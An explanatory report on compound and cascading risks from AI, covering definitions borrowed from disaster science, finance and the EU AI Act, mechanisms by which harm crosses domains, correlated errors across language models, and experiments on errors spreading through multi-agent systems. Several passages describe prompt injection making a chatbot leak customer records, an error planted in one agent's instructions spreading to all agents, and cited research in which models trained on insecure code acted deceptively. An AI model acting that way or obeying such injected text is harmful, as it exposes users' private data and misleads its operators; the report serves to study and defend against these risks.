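# Compound and cascading risks from AI: how harms spread between domains, and how to define and measure them

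## What do "compound" and "cascading" mean when said of AI risks?

Compound and cascading risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks that cross the usual categories of harm. Researchers and regulators mostly sort the harms of AI into categories, such as privacy, misinformation, criminal misuse and technical failure, and assess each category by itself. But a single event can fall into several categories, and harm in one can cause harm in another. The terms "compound" and "cascading" came to AI from the study of natural disasters, where they already had more than one meaning.

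Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website and connects it to the customer database. Someone finds a prompt that makes the chatbot show other people's records, and copies 40,000 names, phone numbers and recent transactions. A criminal group buys the list. It phones the customers using a synthetic copy of the voice on the bank's telephone line, quotes their last few purchases to seem genuine, and persuades some of them to move their savings. The bank then calls everyone on the list to warn them, but many customers now hang up on anyone who claims to be from the bank, so the warnings fail and the fraud continues for longer.

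Before anyone copied a record, the badly guarded link between chatbot and database was a *hazard*, something that could lead to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, makes the same distinction. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as something that could plausibly lead to harm and an "AI incident" as something that has led to harm.

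*Harm* is harder to define. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, say that the literature rarely defines it precisely. They define it very broadly, as any adverse effect or damage to individuals, groups, systems or environments, whether or not anyone intended it. By that definition, both the stolen savings and the customers' lost trust are harms. The OECD's definition is narrower and covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Lost trust would count there only as harm to communities, if at all.

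*Risk* refers to harm that may happen. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines it in *Article 3* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. For the bank, exposure is the number of customers on file, vulnerability is how readily they believe a familiar voice, and capacity includes how quickly the bank can freeze a transfer. Two banks with the same faulty chatbot can therefore face quite different risks.

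An *AI incident* is an event, or series of events, in which an AI system is implicated in harm. (Whether the leak, the calls and the ignored warnings make up one incident or three is a separate problem, and legal definitions do not agree on it.)

### The seven risk domains

A *risk domain* is a broad class of AI risk. The domains named from here on, unless another scheme is mentioned, are those of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks that its makers extracted from 74 earlier frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. With one made-up example each, the domains are:

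1. **Discrimination and toxicity:** a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men.
2. **Privacy and security:** the bank's chatbot hands out customer records.
3. **Misinformation:** a search assistant gives the wrong dose for a common medicine.
4. **Malicious actors:** criminals clone a voice to steal savings.
5. **Human-computer interaction:** a user comes to depend on a companion chatbot and drops out of contact with friends.
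6. **Socioeconomic and environmental:** a publisher replaces its illustrators with an image generator.
7. **AI system safety, failures and limitations:** a driving system misses a pedestrian in heavy rain.

The leak and the fraud are easy to classify under this scheme, but the ignored warnings are harder. Misinformation is the closest domain because it includes the loss of a shared sense of reality, but the warnings were true.

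Some of the repository's subdomain descriptions already include causes and effects. According to the description for privacy, for example, leaked information can assist identity theft, and according to the one for false information, people who act on false beliefs may come to physical harm. The term "cascading failures" appears in only one subdomain, which is part of the seventh domain and covers risks from several AI systems interacting. The repository has no subdomain for a sequence that starts with a loss of privacy and ends in fraud, so an analyst who wants to describe one has to link the subdomains manually and needs terms for those links.

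### Earthquakes, frosts and floods

Disaster researchers have worked on such joins since the 1960s and 1970s, when they began to study how one hazard acts on another. A single earthquake, they learned, could set off as many as 20,000 landslides. The terms multiplied, and Pescaroli and Alexander (2018), in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, warned that overlapping definitions would cause confusion and duplicate research. They proposed to divide the ground between the four words in their title. The same two researchers gave short definitions a year later, as Alexander and Pescaroli (2019), in *What are Cascading Disasters?*:

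- **Compound risk** involves a combination of extreme events or of the things that drive them, such as storms and sea-level rise. Plain coincidence also qualifies, as with an earthquake during a spell of intense cold.
- **Interacting risk** concerns one natural process setting off another, as when an earthquake brings down a hillside.
- **Interconnected risk** arises where natural and human systems meet. In the Czech Republic in 2002, floods swamped industrial premises and caused fires, explosions and toxic smoke.
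- **Cascading risk** concerns disruption that runs through critical infrastructure and the organisations closely tied to it. A long power failure, for example, affects water, fuel, banking and telecommunications.

They add a fifth class, "complex disasters", for events that mix the others. Their main example of a cascade is the March 2011 disaster in north-east Japan. The earthquake killed about 100 people. The tsunami that followed killed at least 19,360, the flooded Fukushima nuclear plant released radiation, and car factories in Europe stopped production. In their account, a cascade is a chain of events in which the later ones can do far more damage than the trigger. Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, similarly describes cascading risk as the kind in which a secondary emergency becomes the main crisis.

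Only the first of the four kinds includes events that coincide by chance. In the other three, one event causes another, and the kinds differ mainly in whether the cause lies in a hillside, a chemical works or a power grid. That difference matters a good deal to civil engineers but less for AI, where almost every link in the sequence is man-made and the classes for natural processes rarely apply.

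Climate scientists adopted the term "compound" and divided it differently. In *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues (2020) define compound events as combinations of climate drivers (such as the weather system behind a flood) or hazards that contribute to risk for society or the environment, and they distinguish four types. The climate examples below come from their slides, *A typology of compound climate and weather events*. The AI examples are invented.

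| Type | What happens | Climate example | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | An existing condition makes a hazard's impact worse | A warm early spring brings out the leaves, and a late frost then damages them | A hospital that trusts its prescribing assistant has let its pharmacists go, so nobody catches the assistant's error |
| Multivariate | Several drivers or hazards together lead to one impact | Heavy rain in two river catchments meets a storm surge at the coast | A cloned voice, leaked account details and instant payments together make a scam succeed |
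| Temporally compounding | Hazards hit the same place one after another | Repeated heavy rain over several weeks floods Lago Maggiore | Three waves of AI-written false notices reach one election office in a month, each finding the staff further behind |
| Spatially compounding | Hazards in several connected places add up | El Niño brings drought to North America, South Africa and north-east Brazil, and maize fails in all of them | Banks in five countries use the same fraud filter, and one bad update blinds it everywhere |

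Zscheischler and colleagues acknowledge that some events fit more than one type. The bank case does, because the leak is both a precondition for the fraud and one of several factors that contribute to it. An event can also fit one of these types even if none of its hazards caused another. For example, El Niño causes drought in both Brazil and South Africa, but neither drought causes the other. El Niño is a *common cause*, a single source of several harms that do not cause one another. The shared fraud filter is also a common cause.

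### Systemic risk

"Systemic risk", a term that often appears alongside these two, comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it through economists' work on the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. A much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its individual parts. A later one, by Schwarcz, emphasizes successive losses along a chain of institutions. In engineering, *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines systemic risk as the part of risk that arises in interdependent systems, where cascading and possibly amplifying pathways shape the consequences. Its example is a power cut that disables water treatment, hospitals and transport, each of which slows the others'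 recovery.

It seems clearer to keep systemic risk and cascading risk separate. Systemic risk is risk to a whole system, such as a market or a public service, and a cascade is one way that such a system can be damaged. The bank's troubles cascaded through several domains, but they would threaten the banking system only if they spread well beyond one bank. Conversely, if every lender in a country used the same faulty credit model, the whole credit market would suffer without one lender's failure causing another's.

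A large risk is not necessarily systemic, either. A billing model that overcharges a million customers by one euro each causes *aggregate harm*, which is small for each customer but serious in total. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this from *collective harm*, the failure of a social or institutional function, which can exceed the total of individual losses. The other features of systemic risk they identify are wide scale, possible irreversibility, and complexity that makes the course of events hard to predict.

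The AI Act has its own definition, in Article 3(65), and it is narrower than any of these. It covers only general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Three conditions apply:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, which the Act equates with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
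- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies that build on the model.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

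Hacker and colleagues object most strongly to the first condition. They would prefer to read "specific" generously, but conclude that the law supports a stricter reading, on which a risk counts only if it is markedly greater with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. This reading excludes any danger that old and new models pose equally, however large it is. Their example is the sexualised fake images that people already make with models well behind the frontier. The bank's chatbot would probably be excluded too, since a small old model can also leak a database.

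The third condition, spread "across the value chain", means that one model's flaw reaches many products, as with the shared fraud filter. It has less to do with cascades, such as harm passing from privacy into fraud, than its wording suggests. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act comes a little closer to describing cascades, because it lists "compounding effects" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. But it then specifies four separate risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

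As an alternative, Hacker and colleagues propose four levels at which systemic risk from AI can arise.

1. **Single model.** Many organisations depend on one model, so that its bias distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together.
2. **Several models.** Models with similar training data or designs fail in step. In finance they may herd, all selling at once and making a market fall steeper.
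3. **Model and platform.** A large online platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale.
4. **Model and institution.** A model becomes part of government, finance or law enforcement. Predictive policing software that learned from biased records sends patrols accordingly, and so entrenches the bias.

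The levels sort risks by where the AI sits, so a single level can include both common causes and cascades. The first level mostly involves common causes. The second can involve either, since models that share a blind spot fail without affecting one another, while models that trade in the same market also react to each other's sales. The last two levels centre on feedback, which is causal.

### The usage from here on

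From this point, "compound" means only that harms in several domains occur together. A *compound incident* has harms in two or more risk domains, whether or not those harms are causally related. *Compound risk* is the risk that harms in several domains occur together or act on one another. "Cascade" adds the claim that one harm or failure caused another, or made it more likely or more severe.

Suppose instead that one faulty update from a software supplier causes the bank's chatbot to leak records and, on the same day, its loan model to start rejecting applicants from certain districts. The incident is compound because it involves both a privacy harm and discrimination, but it is not a cascade, since neither harm caused the other. A reporter who knew only that both things happened at the bank that day would have a *co-occurrence*, two kinds of harm recorded in the same incident, but could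 not yet tell whether the explanation was a common cause, a cascade or coincidence.

"Compound" should mean only that harms occurred together, because recording that is much easier than finding out why. If the word also implied a causal link, every count of compound incidents would assume a link that is still in dispute. Bahmani's review of cascading disasters applied the same distinction when deciding what counted as a cascade. Its grounds for exclusion included mere co-occurrence and the use of "cascade" as a metaphor, and the search went from 3,673 database records to 34 studies covering 43 disasters.

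Other writers use the words differently. PreventionWeb's *Compound risk*, on a website of the UN disaster office, defines "compound" most strictly, requiring that hazards interact and that their joint impact exceed the sum of the separate ones. This definition is hard to apply. To show that the leak and the fraud did more damage together than apart, someone would have to know how much each would have done alone, and neither happened alone. The definition also excludes hazards that merely coincide. A label that included them may seem to tell a planner little, but coincidences matter to planners too, since an earthquake in a cold spell strains the same rescue services twice. There is less to argue about with "cascading", which PreventionWeb's *Cascading risk* describes as a chain reaction in which one hazard or failure triggers others.

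*Increasingly complex climate-related risks*, from the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), defines the terms differently again. Risks can "compound" by acting on one another, "cascade" when one event triggers another, and "aggregate" when independent elements of risk occur together. A coincidence that counts as compound here would be an aggregate risk under those definitions.

Writers on AI also use these terms in different ways. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way interactions between technical and organisational components build up along the AI supply chain. A cascade in this sense could stay within one product and cause harm in only one domain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers both disruptions that feed one another and simultaneous failures with a shared source in its discussion of "compound failure",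 and says an assessment must distinguish the two. This report's usage is close to that.

The phrase "compound AI system" can also cause confusion, because "compound" here describes how the system is built, not the harm it does. Such a system combines several components, such as a language model, a search index and a program that passes requests between them. Engineers study these systems because they fail in ways that their parts do not. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) derives 23 failure modes from 150 incidents in working systems and classifies them by the boundary between components where they occur. The bank's chatbot, with its link to a database, was a compound AI system, and it did set off a compound incident. But such a system can also go offline for an hour, which may do harm in only one domain or none, and an image generator on its own can produce a picture that defames, harasses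 and misleads at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that no EU instrument requires a taxonomy of risks for compound AI systems, "where risks cascade across agent boundaries". An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, so these boundaries separate pieces of software, and a risk could cross several of them without leaving its domain.

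## How does harm in one domain bring about harm in another?

Harm can pass between domains in four ways. A service can fail because another service it needs has failed. One harm can supply the means for a second, as the leaked records did for the fraud at the bank. A harm can weaken the response to another, and two harms can make each other worse. Harms in different domains can also share a common cause. People can easily mistake this for a cascade, but measures that would stop a cascade often do nothing against it.

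### Dependence

Suppose service B needs something from service A, such as power, data or a decision. When A stops, B stops too only if it has no substitute for A and its reserve runs out before A recovers. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can keep running through a six-hour power cut.

AI adds a less obvious version, in which A keeps running but produces wrong output and B acts on it. Because A is still running, B's operators may not notice the problem. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) distinguishes a system that drafts something for a person to review from one that can start transactions or alter records itself. When a person reviews the draft, they have a chance to stop an error before it reaches anything else.

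The best-documented cases of dependence involve physical infrastructure, like the floods and power failures that disaster researchers study. For AI, the evidence so far is mostly about exposure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argues that AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications. It contrasts a bank, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where a failed control system might cut off the supply. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that malfunctions at a wastewater plant and releases untreated effluent, which then harms people's health and marine life. Harm would then spread from the domain of system failure to the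 environmental one. Both the Carnegie comparison and the wastewater example are hypothetical.

This mechanism stops if B has reserves, substitutes, or the ability to work without A for a while. If A's output is wrong, B also needs a way to check it.

### Common cause

Many organisations can be harmed at about the same time when they rely on the same component and something goes wrong with it. For this to happen, whatever triggers the flaw must reach every place that uses the component.

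The 2024 global IT outage, which did not directly involve AI, shows the difference between a common cause and a cascade. A faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. Each device failed because of the update, so saving the first one to crash would not have saved the others. A common cause alone is therefore not a cascade, but it can start one. Any service that stopped because it needed one of the disabled computers was part of a cascade.

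The University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group studied this kind of exposure in *The AI resilience challenge*, announced in the university's *AI Resilience* (2026). According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Their report describes two ways AI losses can reach many companies. *Concentration* means that companies rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. *Correlation* means that apparently separate systems have similar data, designs or decision rules and so go wrong in similar ways, even if no supplier has an outage. Correlation is harder to see, and may come to light only when similar complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits appear at unconnected firms. Both are common causes in the sense used here, although the report describes the losses as spreading.

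The report also sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could reach:

1. Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover.
2. Risks with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once.
3. Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability.
4. Systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine well in advance.

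A risk can move between zones as companies adopt more AI or improve their controls. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the zones are conceptual and have no probabilities of failure attached. Business Quarter adds that the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Since 36 of the 50 people interviewed work for the insurer, the report is good evidence of what a large insurer worries about. Tests of the models themselves are better evidence that separate models fail alike.

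### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models make the same mistakes considerably more often than they would if their errors were independent. In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the 71-model leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

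Models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company, were similar in size, or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that better models may not solve the problem.

Random choice is a lenient standard, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that this was often an attractive option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that the errors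 move together perfectly.) The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also to be expected, since an event that surprises one forecaster will tend to surprise others.

For common causes, it matters even more how often *every* model fails together. Comparing models in pairs cannot show this, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on one question in four. And if the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, they are never all wrong.

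Chen then measured the joint failures of 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%, so joint failure was roughly 2.5 times as common as predicted (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). Seventeen problems is a small sample, and if a few had mistakes in the answer key, they would also count as joint failures. But the pattern recurred on coding tasks, where Chen graded answers by running the code and every model failed on the same 7.9% of tasks.

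Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a smaller group and a different kind of question. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli put the loss of independence into a single number with a formula from survey statistics:

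effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

The panel may have done worse than independent voters would partly because some questions are hard for everyone. It reached 72% accuracy, while independent voters with the same individual error patterns should have reached about 94%. Kohli tested how much of this shortfall came from shared difficulty by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed. Shared difficulty explained only about 7% of it, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. The real share could be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what a language model finds hard.

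The errors that models make on tests turn into simultaneous harm when many organisations put the same kind of case to their models. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring, with real résumés and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably a poor fit whom a careful human recruiter would also have rejected, so not all of the difference is error. But the simulation shows how a harm can concentrate on the same people without one firm's rejection causing another's.

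A shared flaw can also produce different kinds of harm. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings. If a company used such a model for both programming and customer service, the same flaw could make its software insecure and harm its customers.

The usual defence against common causes is to use a variety of components. Another is to catch a flaw before it reaches everyone. For example, a supplier can send an update to 1% of its customers and wait a day before sending it to the rest.

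### Enabling

In enabling, the first harm leaves behind something that someone can use to do further harm, such as a list of names, a password or a recording of a person's voice. That item has to stay useful until it reaches someone with a motive, and the next target has to accept it as genuine. The second step is usually somebody's choice, so its timing is hard to predict, and a stolen list may sit unused for months.

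The evidence on AI is mainly conceptual. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) surveys published attacks and connects failures inside AI systems to harms outside them. One path starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that override its operator's. The model then reveals personal information, which breaches the system's confidentiality and, in turn, people's privacy. The map also includes harms that involve no break-in, since someone can misuse an AI system that works exactly as intended. The map can help find links that a risk assessment might miss, but it doesn't show how often they have occurred, or whether criminals would have managed just as well with data from elsewhere.

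The best defence is to make leaked data useless. A bank can cancel a leaked card number in minutes, but because it cannot replace a customer's voice, it has to stop accepting voices as proof of identity. Keeping less data also helps.

### Weakened response

In this mechanism, the first harm makes the second harder to notice or repair, though the second might have happened anyway. Repair takes staff, time and accurate information, and often the public's cooperation. If false reports swamp an emergency line, callers with real emergencies wait longer. This mechanism requires that the response depend on something the first harm has damaged, and that there be no backup.

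Lost trust can prevent harm as well as spread it. The bank's customers hung up on its warnings, but people who hang up on anyone claiming to be from the bank will also hang up on fraudsters. Whether the distrust makes matters worse overall depends on which calls it stops more often. The argument that misinformation hampers repair is plausible, but judging the size of the effect, or even its direction, requires this sort of detail in each case.

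The evidence about automated checking is firmer. Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers. When Kim and colleagues tested this, each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A company that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes will tend to miss the mistakes that both make.

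People can catch some of those, if they are still there. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities for anyone to step in. A response that does not rely on the damaged resource stops this mechanism, such as a person checking against the original records, or a warning inside the bank's own app instead of a phone call.

### Feedback

In a feedback loop, two harms keep worsening each other unless repair is faster than the damage. Kolt and colleagues describe several such loops. Algorithms that predict house prices can influence real prices, which then influence the next predictions. The output of language models ends up in public data, developers train new models on that data, and old errors and biases may grow with each generation. This second loop is not always harmful, because although training on AI-generated data can degrade a model,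 developers have also used such data to build successful reasoning models.

Harm could also loop back to AI through infrastructure. For example, AI systems may control the water supply that cools the data centres they run on. Pendleton and colleagues likewise stress that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs the power and telecommunications networks that it increasingly helps to manage.

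Cutting either link stops a loop, so it makes sense to cut whichever is easier. For training data, that means leaving out AI-generated text, which is still hard to detect. For the cooling system, it could mean a water supply that staff can control by hand.

### How far can a cascade go?

The simplest arithmetic assumes that each failure triggers, on average, *R* further failures. One failure then leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

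1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

At *R* = 0.5 the total is 2 failures, at 0.8 it is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. A small reduction in *R* therefore prevents the most failures when *R* is high. Lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents five failures, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents about a third of one.

When each failure triggers more than 1 other on average, the formula no longer applies, and the cascade may continue until few things are left to break. But some cascades stop earlier by chance. If the number of failures that each one triggers varies randomly around an average of 1.5 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for such counts), about 42% of cascades stop this way.

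A common cause changes the number of initial failures rather than *R*. If a bad update breaks 20 systems and none of them affects anything else, *R* is zero and the total is 20 failures. If *R* is 0.5, the same update leads to a total of 40.

When harm crosses domains, *R* has to count how many new failures of the same kind each failure eventually causes. Suppose one leak leads to 300 frauds on average. If fraud never causes another leak, the cascade ends there, and *R* for leaks is zero. If one fraud in a thousand gives criminals a bank employee's password and leads to a new leak, each leak causes 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 further leaks. The expected total, including the first leak, is then 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 leaks and 430 frauds. If four frauds in a thousand led to new leaks, each leak would cause 1.2 more, and the cascade could keep growing. A short cascade can therefore be very damaging,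 but a cascade can continue indefinitely only if the later failures cause more of the earlier ones.

Estimating *R* for real harms is much harder. Researchers can measure how errors pass between AI agents in a laboratory, but a harm that passes from privacy into fraud is recorded less completely. Company reports are a poor substitute. Cueto mentions research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics in which Fortune 100 companies reported 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019, an increase driven by AI adoption and supply chains. This figure doesn't measure the strength of the links, and the increase may partly reflect more thorough reporting.

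### Networks that depend on each other

The branching formula treats every failure alike, wherever it happens. The theory of interdependent networks also accounts for the pattern of connections. Kolt and colleagues use its standard example, in which a power failure causes an internet failure, which then causes more power failures.

In the basic model, a node works only while it stays connected to the main body of its network. Take a large network with random links, on average four per node. If *p* is the share of nodes that survive an initial accident and *P* is the share still working at the end, then

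*P* = *p* (1 − e^(−4*P*))

Some of this network keeps working until the accident destroys three quarters of the nodes, and *P* falls smoothly to zero as the damage approaches that point. Now add a second network of the same kind, and pair each node in one with a node in the other so that neither works without its partner. A node has to stay connected in both networks, so the bracket appears twice:

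*P* = *p* (1 − e^(−4*P*))²

This pair of networks collapses suddenly once an accident destroys about 39% of the nodes in one of them. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. So two systems that are each robust alone can be fragile together, and a test that damages each one separately would not reveal that fragility.

The theory suits power grids and data networks better than social harms. It assumes that a node either works or fails, but a person can lose some trust in a bank without losing all of it. It keeps the links fixed during the cascade, whereas people who lose one service look for another, and it leaves out repair. It also assumes that one failure can only make others more likely, but a harm that puts people on their guard, such as a widely reported fraud, can make others less likely. It seems reasonable to apply its warning about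 sudden collapse to AI systems that control physical infrastructure. I expect the theory's thresholds to mean very little for a sequence from leaked data to fraud to public distrust.

### Diversity, isolation and manual fallback

Using several suppliers protects against concentration, since one company's outage no longer stops everything. It protects less well against correlated errors. Chen tested 15 models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 across families on a mixed set of tests. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Errors were therefore only slightly more independent across suppliers than within one. Diversity still has some value, because a varied group of models did better in Chen's tests than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

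Even when some model has the right answer, users may not know which one to believe. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A better way to diversify is to add a different kind of check, such as searching the statutes.

Isolation lowers *R* by cutting the connections through which harm spreads, and Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. But isolation doesn't fix a flaw that both sides already have, so two banks with no connection between them can still reject the same applicants. It can also cut off help, because the connections that carry failures often carry help as well. A hospital that shares no data with its neighbours is safe from their bad records, but it cannot easily send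 them its patients when its own systems fail. Keeping connections that staff can cut quickly in an emergency preserves more of the benefit.

Manual fallback covers more of the mechanisms than either. It replaces a failed service, does not share a model's flaws, and gives people a way to repair damage when the automated response is down. It works only if enough trained people are available. A team that handles 50 cases a day by hand cannot take over all the work of a system that handles 5,000, so it has to keep the urgent cases and let the others wait. The St. Gallen and Zurich researchers therefore advise companies to test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to other systems and, as Netzwoche reports, run critical processes without AI. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky similarly calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that the failure of one component does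 not cause a system-wide outage.

However, AI can also make systems more resilient. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more capable systems and better detection of cyber threats among the possible benefits for infrastructure operators. If an AI monitor detects problems early, fewer failures lead to others.

An example with invented figures shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose that *R* is 0.8 at a utility without AI, so an initial failure leads to 5 failures in total, including itself. An AI monitor lowers *R* to 0.4, and the total falls to about 1.7. The utility then lays off its experienced operators, so when the monitor is down, *R* rises to 0.95 and the total to 20. If the monitor is down in 1% of incidents, the average total is still under 2, and the utility is much safer than it was without AI. The advantage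 disappears once the monitor is down in about 18% of incidents.

An ordinary monitor would be down far less often than that by chance. But if it needs the same power supply, cloud provider or model as the equipment it watches, it could well be down during the incidents that matter. The objection is therefore strongest where AI tools can keep working when the rest of the system fails and the organisation keeps its operators. Pendleton and colleagues want such precautions in place now, before they become too difficult or expensive to add. A utility that has lost its experienced operators would first have to find and train new ones.

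## What do experiments show about errors spreading between AI agents?

In experiments, an error planted in one AI agent can reach every other agent in its group within a few messages, but ordinary errors often shrink or stop spreading. How far an error spreads depends on how it is worded, which agent receives it first, and whether anything checks it before the next agent uses it.

Groups of AI agents are convenient for studying cascades because researchers can start a cascade on purpose. They choose the error and the agent that receives it, record every message, and then run the same task without the error. Repeating both versions many times averages out the randomness in the agents' answers, so any remaining difference is the effect of the error. Incident records don't allow this comparison because researchers can't observe what would have happened without the initial failure, such as a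 bank leaking its customer list.

In most of these groups, each agent is a language model with its own role, such as planning, writing code or reviewing. The agents connect in a few standard ways. In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. In a *star*, a central agent hands out tasks and collects the results. In a *mesh*, every agent reads everything the others write.

### How a planted error spreads

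Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used software frameworks, two for each of these arrangements, with three or four agents in each group. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. Then they counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five frameworks every agent ended up adopting the notice, and in the sixth 89.2% did on average. The reviewers included in some groups did not reliably stop the spread.

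To describe the spread, they used a formula much like those for epidemics. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error at round *t*. Let *β* be the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and *δ* the chance that an agent drops it again. Then

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − *β sⱼ*(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that already had the error and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly pick it up. The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the error on. In the mesh, the best-fitting *β* was 0.37, so an agent that reads the output of one agent with the error has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. The chance is 60% with two such agents and 84% with four.

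The formula counts each repetition as an independent chance to be persuaded, even when all four colleagues copied the error from the same place. Four copies are no better evidence than one, but a language model may still be swayed by the repetition. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, calls this tendency conformity bias. Developers train models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can make them defer to what appears to be the majority view.

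Xie and colleagues derived from the formula that *βρ* must exceed *δ* for an error to grow early on. The spectral radius of the network, *ρ*, measures how strongly its connections reinforce each other. For five agents, *ρ* is 4 in a mesh and 2 in a star. The ratio *βρ*/*δ* plays much the same role as *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers.

In a one-way chain, however, *ρ* is zero, so the condition predicts no growth for any value of *β*. Yet when the researchers planted a codeword in a chain of five agents, it reached 92% of them. The condition describes growth that feeds on itself through loops, and a chain has none, but an error can still travel from one end to the other. A system can therefore pass this test and still let an error spread to nearly all its agents.

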